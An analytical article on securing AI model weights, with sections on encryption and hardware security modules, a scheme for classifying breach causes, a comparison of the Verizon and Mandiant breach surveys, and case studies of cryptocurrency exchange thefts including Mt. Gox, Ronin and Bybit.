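# Where real security breaches happen and what that says about protecting model weights

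## Model weights and the ways a secret can be lost

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable models secret and let customers reach those models only over the internet, where the company can refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's limits. Keeping a file away from people who want it is an old problem, and other institutions have a long record of failing at it. Cryptocurrency exchanges guard the keys that move their customers' money, certificate authorities guard the keys they use to vouch for websites, and intelligence agencies guard documents and hacking tools. Each breach (an incident in which someone obtains protected data, money or signing power without permission) is evidence about which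 protections fail first.

### What a thief gets

During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the model answers a question by putting it through a very long series of multiplications with them. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI described weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files". In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size as 2.8 trillion numbers in 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per number. A file of that size fits on one portable drive and takes roughly three and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

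Most of the cost of a model is in making it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of producing about 750 words with a finished model at less than half a cent. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs computers and the model's architecture (the layout of the calculation), which RAND thought it possible to infer from the weights. The thief does not necessarily need unusual computers. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed version of Kimi K3, runs on a single server with eight graphics processors (GPUs).

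According to a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a weight file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training method helps only someone with the data, engineers and computing power to apply it. The study adds that some methods may be worth more in the long run than any single model, because they help to build every later one. The refusals that a developer trains into a model give little protection once someone else has the file, because removing them takes little skill or money. The Centre for Future Generations points to thousands of "uncensored" versions of openly published models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

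The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put openly published models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so stealing a leading closed model would give a thief very roughly a year's lead over what anyone can download for free. That limited gain is a fair reason not to treat every weight file as a state secret. But a year may matter a great deal to a rival government, and a model its developer has not released could be further ahead than the published comparison suggests.

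Theft of weights is also permanent. The developer may not notice it, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. A company can change a stolen password so that it stops working, but it can't disable stolen weights. Even if the developer trains a new model, the thief can still run the stolen one. Willison found seven companies already selling access to Kimi K3 when its weights were deliberately released, which suggests how fast stolen weights could spread. In 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model whose weights had leaked permanently.

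### Encryption and the key

Encryption, the usual tool for keeping a file secret, scrambles the file so that only someone with the key can restore it. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the key to the combination of a safe, because even the strongest safe gives no protection against someone who knows the combination.

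In a notary's office with such a safe, the papers inside are the encrypted data and the combination is the key. The notary also has a seal to prove to strangers that a document is authentic. Only the notary can press it, but anyone can compare the impression with a specimen in a public register. A digital signature works the same way. The signer keeps a private key, which makes signatures, and publishes a matching public key, which can only check them. A thief who copies the private key can forge signatures that pass every check, because they are mathematically valid.

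Now suppose the notary bolts the seal inside a locked machine. A clerk feeds in a document and it comes out sealed, but nobody, including the notary, can take the seal out. A hardware security module (HSM) protects a cryptographic key in the same way. NIST's glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* describes a physical device that safeguards and manages keys and does the cryptographic work itself. Payment systems commonly use HSMs, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's entry of the same name. However, the machine seals any document fed into it, so a burglar who gets into the office could still use it to seal deeds without taking the seal.

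Encryption replaces a large secret with a small one. A common cipher, AES, can use a 256-bit (32-byte) key to protect a weight file nearly fifty billion times the key's size. There are 2<sup>256</sup> possible keys, about 10<sup>77</sup>. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10<sup>51</sup> years to try them all. Someone who holds only the encrypted file is therefore much better off looking for the key than attacking the cipher, provided the mathematics is as strong as it looks.

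Encrypting model weights shifts the secret from a 1.56-terabyte file to a 32-byte key. The key fits inside a hardware security module (HSM), which the weights do not, and the developer can then keep encrypted copies of the weights on ordinary disks. But the key is also small enough to leak in a text message or a photograph of a screen. RAND counted the size of weight files as an advantage for the defender, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to spot or block, and that advantage doesn't extend to the key. A thief still has to take the encrypted file as well, but a developer who trusts the encryption may guard those copies less closely.

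Running a model means doing arithmetic on its weights, which requires full access to the decrypted numbers, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating on data while it stays encrypted, was not yet mature enough for large AI models. The machines that answer customers' questions therefore ordinarily have readable weights in memory. A hardware security module (HSM) can sign with a key without releasing it because signing is a small calculation, but running a model with trillions of weights is too large a calculation to do inside one. RAND recommended developing HSM-like devices for AI models.

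The nearest thing so far is confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted in memory and shielded from the machine's own operators. VentureBeat reported that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in 2026, extends this protection across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. It helps only while the weights are inside the protected hardware. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, an attacker can still steal them from a badly protected backup elsewhere.

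### Sorting a breach by cause

An attacker might therefore target the file, the key, the memory of a running server, or a person with access to any of them. The causes of successful attacks fall into six classes.

| Cause class | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptanalysis | The attacker defeats the mathematics of a cipher, signature or protocol without having the key. | A mathematician finds a shortcut that recovers the weights from the encrypted file. |
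| Implementation failure | Sound cryptography fails through faulty code or faulty use. | A program made the key from predictable random numbers, and the attacker works out which ones. |
| Key compromise | The attacker steals or misuses a key, password or access token that someone stored, shared or guarded badly. | An engineer leaves the storage password in a shared document. |
| Insider act | Someone with legitimate access, whether an employee, contractor or partner, commits the breach. | A researcher copies the weights before joining a competitor. |
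| Social engineering | The attacker deceives a person into giving access or approving an action. | A caller posing as the IT desk gets an engineer to approve a login. |
| Software flaw | A bug or wrong setting in ordinary software lets the attacker in. | The attacker uses a zero-day (a flaw for which no fix exists yet) in a remote-access program. |

An attack counts as cryptanalysis rather than implementation failure if it would still work against flawless code used as its designers intended, because then the mathematics itself has failed. Heartbleed, a bug that became public in 2014, was in OpenSSL, a software library that much of the internet uses to encrypt its traffic. The mathematics of that encryption was still sound, so Heartbleed was an implementation failure. It was also an ordinary programming bug, so it belongs under software flaw too.

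"Insider act" is an awkward class because it names who did something, while the other five name what happened. An employee who steals a key falls under both insider act and key compromise. VERIS, the incident vocabulary Verizon uses in its breach reports, has the same problem. It records the actor and the action separately, and its seven categories of action are malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. But the Center for Threat-Informed Defense notes that "misuse" describes the actor rather than a behaviour.

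Those seven categories are also too broad to answer a question about cryptography. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* defines hacking as any attempt to access or harm data without permission by bypassing "logical security mechanisms", so a broken cipher, a stolen password and an exploited bug would all count as hacking.

Four rules apply to anyone who codes a breach, that is, who reads an account of it and assigns the classes:

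1. Record the first way in, or initial access vector. Most breach reports count this.
2. Record the decisive step, the one at which the attacker gained the power to take the protected thing.
3. Assign every class that either step calls for. Real attacks typically chain several methods, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress, and a single label throws part of the chain away. The class totals will then add up to more than the number of breaches.
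4. Mark separately whether the attack came through a supplier or partner. A third-party compromise is a route, and it can go with any of the six classes.

Where the public account leaves a step out, the coder should enter "unknown" and resist guessing.

Here is an invented incident to try the rules on. A small firm labels data for an AI developer. Someone calls the firm's help desk, claims to be an engineer locked out of an account, and persuades the clerk to reset the login. Among the firm's files, the caller finds an access token for the developer's cloud storage. The token, a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password, has no expiry date. Two nights later, the caller uses it to download 300 gigabytes of the developer's test data.

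Coder A follows the attack from its beginning, while Coder B reasons that the developer is the victim and starts when the attacker first reaches the developer's own systems.

| | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| First way in | Social engineering | Key compromise |
| Decisive step | Key compromise | Key compromise |
| Classes | Social engineering, key compromise | Key compromise |
| Third-party route | Yes | Yes |

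Two coders can both read the same breach reports correctly and still produce different totals. Suppose that in twenty of a hundred breaches, the attacker deceived a supplier's staff and then reached the developer through the supplier. Another ten began with a deceptive email to the victim's own staff, and the remaining seventy involved no deception. Coder A reports social engineering as the first way in for thirty breaches, while coder B reports only ten because he leaves out the deception at the supplier. A third coder who lists victims instead of attacks would enter each of the twenty twice, once for the supplier and once for the developer, and end up with 120 breaches.

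So a threefold difference between two surveys may reflect nothing about attackers, though a hundredfold difference would be much harder to explain this way. In this example, the label for the decisive step is less likely to vary than the label for the first way in, but it could still vary. Someone could reasonably blame the storage service for accepting a token that never expired, call that a wrong setting, and add software flaw to the list.

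### Grades of attacker and levels of security

The cause of a breach is half of what a defender needs to know. The other half is how much effort the attacker can spend, since a lock that defeats a hobbyist may not delay an intelligence service. RAND sorted attacks on weights into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and access behind them. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to hold against the grade with the same number. (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the definitions but write WSL1 to WSL5, to separate the protection of weights from the protection of research ideas.)

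| Grade | The attacker | The matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise spends several days and up to $1,000. | SL1 can likely stop these amateur attempts. |
| OC2 | One capable professional spends several weeks and up to $10,000, using tools already at hand. | SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attacks of this kind. |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million, or an insider uses the access that comes with the job. | SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders. |
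| OC4 | A hundred specialists with a state's legal cover and infrastructure spend a year and up to $10 million. | SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state groups. |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, spend years and up to $1 billion. | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. |

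The more cautious wording in the last row is justified, since RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND based the levels on interviews with about thirty experts and a search for real cases of each of 38 attack methods. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is useful as a shared vocabulary, but nobody has measured how often a system at a given level fails.

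RAND scored the feasibility of each attack method for a single operation and warned that repeated attempts raise the odds of success. If, for illustration, each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. RAND estimates that the most capable states can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, though not all against one company.

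RAND explicitly excludes insiders from the SL2 threat model and adds them only at SL3, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A developer that truthfully reports SL2 has therefore made no claim about protection against its own employees and contractors. RAND put a disgruntled researcher in the same grade as a criminal syndicate with a million dollars because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures overlap only in part. SL3 calls for fewer people with access to the weights, software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them, and multi-party authorisation, which means that two or more people must approve a sensitive action. These measures also hinder an outsider who has taken over an employee's account, because the computer can't distinguish that outsider from the employee.

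## What the general breach reports count

Two annual breach surveys found that software flaws were the most common way attackers got in. The share was 31% in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* and 32% in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*. The figures are this close partly by luck, since the two companies count different victims and sort them differently.

Verizon collects anonymised cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and cyber insurers, and converts them all to VERIS, a common format for describing security incidents. The 2026 edition of its report covers more than 22,000 breaches from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Mandiant, an incident-response business owned by Google, counts only the break-ins its own staff investigated during 2025, which took them more than 500,000 hours.

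Verizon defines a "breach" as a confirmed disclosure of data to someone without permission to have it. If an attacker got a hardware security module (HSM) to sign a fraudulent payment but read no files, Verizon would call that an "incident", its wider term, and would not count it among the 22,000 breaches. The survey is therefore a reasonable guide to the theft of files, including model weights, but a poor one for stolen money and forged signatures.

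### How attackers first get in

| First way in, according to Verizon | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 20% | 31% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Credential abuse | 22% | 13% |
| Pretexting | No separate figure | 6% |

These rows cover about two-thirds of the breaches because Verizon charts only some of the vectors. In phishing, the attacker sends a message and waits for someone to act on it. In pretexting, the attacker plays a role and steers the victim through a live conversation, often by phone.

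Credential abuse, which means logging in with someone else's password or token, fell from 22% to 13%, partly because Verizon added pretexting as a separate category. If a caller persuades a help desk to reset a password and then logs in with the new one, that now counts as pretexting, but it could previously have counted as credential abuse. Verizon calculates that credential abuse would have stood at 16% without the new category, so the change in counting accounts for three points of the nine-point fall.

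Verizon also excludes from these shares about 2,500 breaches that employees caused by mistake or by misusing legitimate access. Including them would lower the share for software flaws from 31% to roughly 27% of all breaches, which is still the largest share. The share for software flaws also varies by industry, from 20% in healthcare to 42% in retail, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026).

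Slow patching probably explains some of the rise. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws that scanners found on their systems, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median fix took 43 days. They also had more to fix, as the median organisation faced 16 such flaws, up from 11. There also seems to be a limit to how fast organisations patch, since 60% to 70% of these flaws were still open a week after detection in every year that Verizon examined.

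Faster patching would not have stopped every attack. The three flaws that Mandiant saw most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all first exploited as zero-days (before a patch existed). At least four groups were probably exploiting the SAP flaw before SAP released a patch in April 2025, and six more began exploiting it afterwards.

One criminal gang used the Oracle flaw against more than 100 organisations, and a campaign like that can add a hundred victims to the count for software flaws. A spy who wants one particular company's files may well use a different method.

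Both datasets end in 2025, before AI models became much better at finding software flaws in 2026. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Verizon updated its text shortly before publication to tell readers to prepare for many patches as AI-assisted researchers disclosed the flaws they had found. The share of breaches attributed to software flaws could easily be higher in the next edition.

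Figures about AI are another reason to check the full reports. Verizon's web page for the 2026 edition has "15%" beside a line about attack techniques that generative AI now supports, but the figure in the report is a count, not a percentage. Among 793 malicious users whom Anthropic had caught on its platform, the median user sought AI help with about 15 different techniques.

### Why the percentages overlap

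A human element, such as a deceived or careless employee, was present in 62% of Verizon's breaches. Third parties were involved in 48%. The share was the same for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for restoring them. These shares add up to more than 100% because Verizon gives each breach every label that fits. If the first two shares are percentages of the same set of breaches, at least 10% of those breaches involved both a human element and a third party, since 62% and 48% add up to 110%.

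The third-party figure needs particular care, because Mandiant puts third-party compromise at only 5%. Most of this gap is probably a matter of definition. Verizon counts three kinds of case:

- An attacker exploits a flaw in a supplier's product, or hides a back door in it, and so gets into the customer's own systems.
- An attacker takes the customer's data from a supplier that was storing it.
- An attacker breaks into a supplier and uses its connection or credentials to reach the customer.

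The first kind includes most exploited software flaws, since most companies run software that somebody else wrote. If an attacker exploits a flaw in a company's own copy of an Oracle program, Verizon records third-party involvement and Mandiant records an exploit. Mandiant reserves "third-party compromise" for attackers who break into one organisation and use that access to reach others. Verizon's 48% is much too high as a measure of attacks that arrive through a supplier's network or staff. Exploited flaws also rose, so Verizon's definition must account for some of the increase from 30% the year before.

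The results depend just as much on which stage of the attack is counted. Credential abuse was the first way in for 13% of breaches, but it occurred at some stage in 39%. Exploited flaws were the first way in for 31% and occurred at some stage in 32%, though these two figures cover slightly different sets of breaches. This suggests that attackers use flaws mainly to get in, and use passwords and tokens to move around once they are inside.

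### Mandiant's cases and the difference in the cloud

Mandiant records one initial entry method for each investigation where it could identify one, so the methods' shares add up to 100%. The methods rank very differently in the figures SecurityWeek reported for intrusions into cloud services, which are computing and software that customers rent over the internet.

| First way in | All Mandiant investigations | Cloud intrusions |
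|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
| Insider | 6% | 14% |
| Third-party compromise | 5% | 17% |

Another 10% of all investigations fall under "prior compromise", where one group broke in and a second group took over its access, sometimes within 30 seconds. That label doesn't show how the first group got in. "Stolen credentials" also leaves the original cause unclear, because it typically means that the first sign of trouble was a login with a valid password. Some of those attacks may have begun with a phone call that nobody reported.

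Email phishing has fallen steadily in Mandiant's cases, from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while phishing in Verizon's breaches has stayed at 16%. Verizon's category also includes text messages and covers a different population of victims, so the two trends could both be accurate.

Exploits matter much less in the cloud because the provider runs the underlying machines and does much of the patching. According to Verizon, customers usually still have to decide who can log in and what they can do, and they are not very good at it. In one dataset, 37% of organisations had an administrator account on rented cloud infrastructure without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud systems.

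In a campaign from the first half of 2025, attackers got into cloud services without exploiting any bug. Callers persuaded employees to give up credentials and authorise what looked like a legitimate business application. The attackers controlled this version, which gave them access to the company's data. SecurityWeek attributes the high share for voice phishing largely to two groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, so the order in the cloud column could change quickly if either group stopped or switched methods. The low figure for exploits seems less likely to change, because it follows from how cloud services divide the work between provider and customer.

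Most of the insiders in Mandiant's investigations were North Korean IT workers, who use false or stolen identities to get remote jobs and send their pay to the regime. These cases are both insider acts and social engineering, because the employer granted the access but was deceived about who was getting it. Verizon roughly estimates that there are a few thousand of these workers, and it cites researchers who have seen them moving towards AI-focused jobs. Mandiant also found criminals bribing employees and contractors for their credentials.

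North Korean IT workers are hard to spot. The median time from the first evidence of an intrusion to its detection was 122 days for these workers and for espionage, compared with 14 days across all investigations (up from 11 in 2024). Extortion lowers the overall median because criminals who want a ransom have to contact the victim. When victims learned of the break-in from the attacker, the median was seven days.

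Someone who copies weights has no reason to announce it, so 122 days is the more relevant number. It covers only the intrusions that somebody eventually noticed. Having that much time also weakens the protection that comes from a weight file's size. Copying a file the size of Kimi K3 over 122 days needs only about 1.2 megabits per second, less than a high-definition video stream.

### How a 32% and a 90% can both be true

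Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that identity weaknesses mattered in almost 90% of its cases. This is compatible with two surveys that rank software flaws first, because Unit 42 recorded whether a weakness contributed to the attack, not how the attack began.

In a hypothetical breach, an attacker exploits a flaw in a company's remote-access gateway and finds an administrator's password in the gateway's memory. That account has no second login step and can read every file in storage. The attacker logs in and downloads what he wants.

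| Measure | How the case counts |
|---|---|
| Mandiant: first way in | Exploit |
| Verizon: first way in | Software flaw |
| Verizon: credential abuse at any stage | Yes |
| Verizon: third-party involvement | Yes, if another company made the gateway |
| Unit 42: identity weakness that mattered | Yes |

If every attack looked like this one, software flaws would account for 100% of first entries and identity weaknesses would matter in 100% of cases. The 90% figure also covers a broader category than Verizon's 39% for credential abuse. An account with far too many permissions is an identity weakness even if nobody stole its password. The broader category requires more judgement, because almost any large organisation has some excessive permissions and an investigator has to decide whether they made a difference.

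Still, Verizon's own data on what happens after attackers get in supports Unit 42's emphasis. Verizon checked which defences would counter each catalogued technique for stealing credentials or gaining higher privileges on a system. Restricting permissions helps against about 65% of the techniques, and patching against only about 10%. In 16% of the organisations whose permissions Verizon's contributors mapped, an attacker who started with an ordinary account had at least an 80% chance of reaching a key administrator account or system.

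Patching makes it less likely that an attacker gets into a developer's systems, while permissions largely determine whether an attacker who has got into an engineer's laptop can reach the weights.

### Broken ciphers in the VERIS data

None of these figures covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. VERIS also divides its seven broad categories into "varieties" such as brute force or SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form). Verizon's top varieties for 2026 are ransomware (48% of breaches), stolen credentials (36%), exploited flaws (32%) and back doors or remote-control channels (16%), and none of these requires breaking a cipher.

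This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the general surveys don't provide a usable rate for cryptanalysis. A list of the most common varieties can show that cryptanalysis is not common, but not whether the count is zero or fifty. The second-largest group, after ransomware, is "Other", which covers hacking and malware that investigators knew had happened but could not classify. If someone quietly decrypted a stolen file, the case might end up there, or the victim might never learn of it.

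Ransomware offers an indirect test of whether victims can break strong encryption. The Akira gang's program, for example, encrypts a victim's files with a fast cipher, then encrypts the cipher's key with a public key whose matching private key the gang keeps. Victims have a strong reason to break this encryption, since the median ransom in Verizon's data was $139,875. Yet Mandiant reports that ransomware gangs now systematically attack backups to stop victims from recovering, which would achieve little if victims could ordinarily break the encryption. This evidence is limited because the victims are mostly businesses, not intelligence agencies with their own mathematicians.

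Password cracking belongs under key compromise, although it can look like cryptanalysis, because a long random password would have defeated it. Computers usually store a password as a hash, a scrambled value that nobody can practically turn back into the password. An attacker who steals the hashes guesses a password, scrambles the guess in the same way and checks for a match. Guessing is easier when people use exposed or shared passwords. In the median organisation, about 4% of accounts had a password that earlier breaches had exposed, and about 6% shared a password with another account. If an outdated hashing method made the guessing quick, the coder should also record implementation failure.

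### Which figures fit an AI developer

Mandiant's cases are the closer match for a leading AI developer. High-tech companies were its largest group of clients in 2025, at 17% of investigations. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its cases and ransomware in 13%, whereas 48% of the breaches Verizon counted involved ransomware. State-backed attackers are also prominent in Mandiant's data. Its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024.

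In the roughly one-third of breaches in Verizon's report where the victim's size is known, 94% of the victims had no more than 1,000 employees. The report's figures therefore fit an AI developer's suppliers better than the developer itself. A small firm that labels training data probably faces much the same mixture of ransomware, unpatched software and reused passwords as any other small firm.

Mandiant's cloud figures are more relevant to a developer that keeps its weights in rented cloud storage. In those figures, deceived staff, stolen credentials, insiders and suppliers were each much more common than exploits. The overall figures are more relevant to a developer that runs its own data centre, with its own gateways facing the internet. Many companies will use both cloud storage and their own data centres. Neither set of figures is a perfect match. Many of the cloud cases, for example,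 involved customer records in business software, and far more employees need access to those records than to a weight file.

Neither survey is much help on insiders. Verizon recorded 766 breaches through deliberate misuse of access. Where it knew the motive, 60% were for convenience, as when an employee emails files home to keep working, and 4% were for espionage. An engineer who copies weights to a personal machine for convenience still puts them at risk, but that is a different problem from an engineer who sells them. There were a few dozen espionage cases at most, spread over every kind of organisation, which is too few to estimate how often an AI researcher with access to weights might be recruited or bribed.

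## Thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges

A cryptocurrency exchange trades digital money such as bitcoin for its customers and usually stores it for them. Verizon's survey leaves out most thefts from exchanges because it counts a breach only when data leaks. These thefts are still good evidence of how organisations lose secrets, because anyone who gets an exchange's keys can take the money they control.

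A blockchain is a public ledger, kept on many computers, that records how many coins each address holds. To move coins out of an address, someone signs a transfer with that address's private key. The computers check the signature but cannot check who made it. A thief can therefore steal coins by copying the key, using it where it is stored, or getting its owner to sign the wrong transfer.

Cryptocurrency transfers are public, so an exchange finds it harder to hide a loss than an ordinary company. Thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest exchange, in October 2026, and the analysis firm Elliptic traced the money through about 12,000 wallets (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*). No bank can cancel such transfers, but the issuers of some tokens can freeze those tokens. Binance (2026) put the amount frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion,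 or 45% of the loss. When the exchange Bitget lost $387.5 million, issuers froze only $318,000 (White, *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals*).

Exchanges also face attacks by a state. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, attributed $2.02 billion (59%) of the $3.41 billion stolen in 2025 to North Korea, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025).

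### Hot wallets, cold wallets and shared approval

Customers expect to withdraw their money quickly, so an exchange keeps some coins in a hot wallet, whose keys are on computers connected to the internet. Software signs each payment without a person's approval (Donnelly, 2026, *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*). One Binance hot wallet had sent 18.9 million payments, far too many for staff to check one at a time. Exchanges usually keep the rest of their coins in cold wallets, whose keys stay offline, often on small devices that sign only when somebody presses a button.

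A multi-signature wallet adds a second protection by releasing money only when several key holders sign. Suppose a wallet needs three signatures out of five, and each holder independently has a 10% chance of having their key stolen in a given year. The chance that three or more keys are stolen that year is then about 0.9%. The benefit shrinks quickly if a single event can compromise several holders.

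Attackers can also divert deposits before they reach the protected wallet, which doesn't require its keys. In 2016 an intruder altered the systems of the exchange Gatecoin so that new deposits skipped its multi-signature cold storage and went to hot wallets, which the intruder then emptied. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) lists the case as a compromise of a central server.

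### Studies of exchange breaches

Moore and Christin's *Beware the Middleman* (2013) followed 40 bitcoin exchanges over the three years to January 2013. Eighteen of them (45%) closed, and nine suffered breaches. Busier exchanges were less likely to close but more likely to suffer a breach, a result that *Economic Analyses of Security Investments on Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2019) discusses. In a follow-up with Szurdi, Moore and Christin covered 80 exchanges founded between 2010 and 2015. Attackers had breached 25 of them, and 15 of those later closed. These studies measured how often exchanges failed and how much a breach endangered the business. They did not aim to classify breaches by technical cause.

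Oosthoek and Doerr coded 36 breaches of bitcoin exchanges in VERIS, the classification scheme Verizon uses, for *From Hodl to Heist* (2020). They judged that relatively lax security had made all but three of the attacks possible, and they found that the use of stolen credentials was declining. Thirty-six cases are too few for precise percentages, and the researchers had to rely on what the victims chose to publish.

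The long table of incidents in *SoK* (2023), an academic survey of wallet security, shows how little victims publish. It attributes three exchange thefts between February 2018 and March 2019 to insiders. It blames other losses on phishing, a stolen private key, and forged entries in the internet's address system that sent customers to a copy of the real site. It gives no specific cause for several of the largest thefts, including that of $560 million from the Japanese exchange Coincheck. A tally of the known causes could therefore be badly skewed if exchanges are more willing to admit some causes than others. For example, an exchange might well prefer to blame a rogue employee rather than its own key storage.

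A few well-investigated thefts are more informative than the tallies, because their investigators traced the steps between the first intrusion and the loss.

### Mt. Gox and the copied key file

The Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox handled nearly 80% of the world's bitcoin trading before it went bankrupt in 2014, according to *Secure User-friendly Blockchain Modular Wallet Design Using Android & OP-TEE* (2025). About 24,000 customers lost access to their deposits, and the loss was roughly $460 million. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of Bitcoin* (2017) puts the loss at 744,408 bitcoins. Mt. Gox later found about 200,000 bitcoins in an old wallet, and the usual estimate of the loss is now around 650,000.

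Kim Nilsson, of the investigating group WizSec, reconstructed the theft from the public ledger and leaked company records:

1. In September 2011 someone copied the file that held the hot wallet's private keys.
2. Mt. Gox kept using the same keys, so new deposits went on arriving at addresses that the thief could empty.
3. The exchange's software mistook some of the thief's transfers for deposits and credited customers with about 40,000 bitcoins that it had never received.
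4. By the middle of 2013 the thief had taken about 630,000 bitcoins.

Mt. Gox blamed its loss on a weakness in bitcoin. An outsider could change a transfer's identifying number without invalidating the signature, and a careless exchange might then conclude that the payment had failed and send it again. Decker and Wattenhofer tested this explanation in 2014 against more than a year of network traffic. They found that thieves could have taken at most 386 bitcoins this way before Mt. Gox stopped withdrawals, which is less than 0.1% of the loss.

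The decisive step in the Mt. Gox theft was compromising the exchange's private keys. How the thief reached the file that held them is still unknown. Investigators found that Mt. Gox had no version control, meaning no systematic record of changes to its code, which made a long intrusion easier. The theft went on for about two years even though every stolen coin moved across a public ledger, a record that copying a file of model weights would not leave.

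### Ronin and the fifth signature

Ronin is a bridge, a service that moves tokens between two blockchains, and players of the online game Axie Infinity used it to move money into and out of the game. Each withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. In March 2022 thieves obtained five signatures and took about $600 million. The account below comes from the game's developer, Sky Mavis, except for the job offer, which two people with knowledge of the matter described to journalists.

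1. Someone posing as a recruiter offered a Sky Mavis engineer a well-paid job. After several interviews the engineer opened a document containing the offer, which installed spyware.
2. The attackers moved through the company's network and gained control of the four validators that Sky Mavis ran.
3. They got the fifth signature from a validator belonging to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users. In November 2021 the DAO had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.
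4. The attackers approved two withdrawals. Sky Mavis noticed six days later, when a customer could not withdraw money.

The first way in was social engineering and the decisive step was key compromise. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

A simple calculation shows how much protection the bridge had given up before the theft. Suppose again that each organisation has a 10% chance of a serious compromise in a given year. If nine independent organisations each run one validator, the chance of losing at least five validators is about 0.09%. If one company runs four of the nine, a thief can succeed by compromising that company and any one of the other five organisations, and the chance rises to about 4%. Once that company can also sign for a fifth validator, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single key. The 10% is invented, but the real bridge did come to depend on one company's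 security, without any change to its cryptography.

Even when a key is split among more holders, its security still depends on how they store and combine their parts. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* describes a theft from Chainflip, a trading service that split its signing key among 150 validators. A transfer needed 100 of them, and the service replaced the key every three days, but the thief's transfer still carried a valid signature. Chainflip said it had found how the key was exposed but did not publish the explanation.

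### Bybit and the transaction that nobody could read

In February 2025 the exchange Bybit lost $1.46 billion from the multi-signature cold wallet where it kept its ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Its signers had followed their usual procedure and kept possession of their keys. *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the attackers got in through a software developer's laptop at an outside company. That company was Safe, whose website Bybit's staff used to prepare and approve transfers. Investigators from Sygnia and Verichains, working for Bybit, and from Mandiant, working for Safe, established how the attack unfolded.

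1. On 4 February the developer's laptop ran a malicious project disguised as a stock-trading simulator.
2. The attackers took tokens from the laptop that showed the developer as already logged in, so they could enter Safe's cloud account without passing the second login check themselves.
3. On 19 February they altered the code of Safe's website. The new code acted only when certain wallets, including Bybit's, were preparing a transfer, so other customers saw nothing unusual.
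4. On 21 February Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer from the cold wallet. The website displayed the transfer they expected but sent a different one to their signing devices.
5. The small devices showed the transaction as code that a person could not readily interpret. The signers trusted the website and approved.
6. The transaction replaced the program controlling the wallet with one that the attackers had written. They could then empty the wallet without any further signature.
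7. About two minutes later, they restored the website's original code.

Bybit's signers approved a falsified transaction. Every signature was genuine, and the signing devices worked as designed. Under the rules set out earlier, the decisive step was therefore social engineering, preceded by a key compromise at Safe. The route was a third-party compromise, even in Mandiant's narrow sense.

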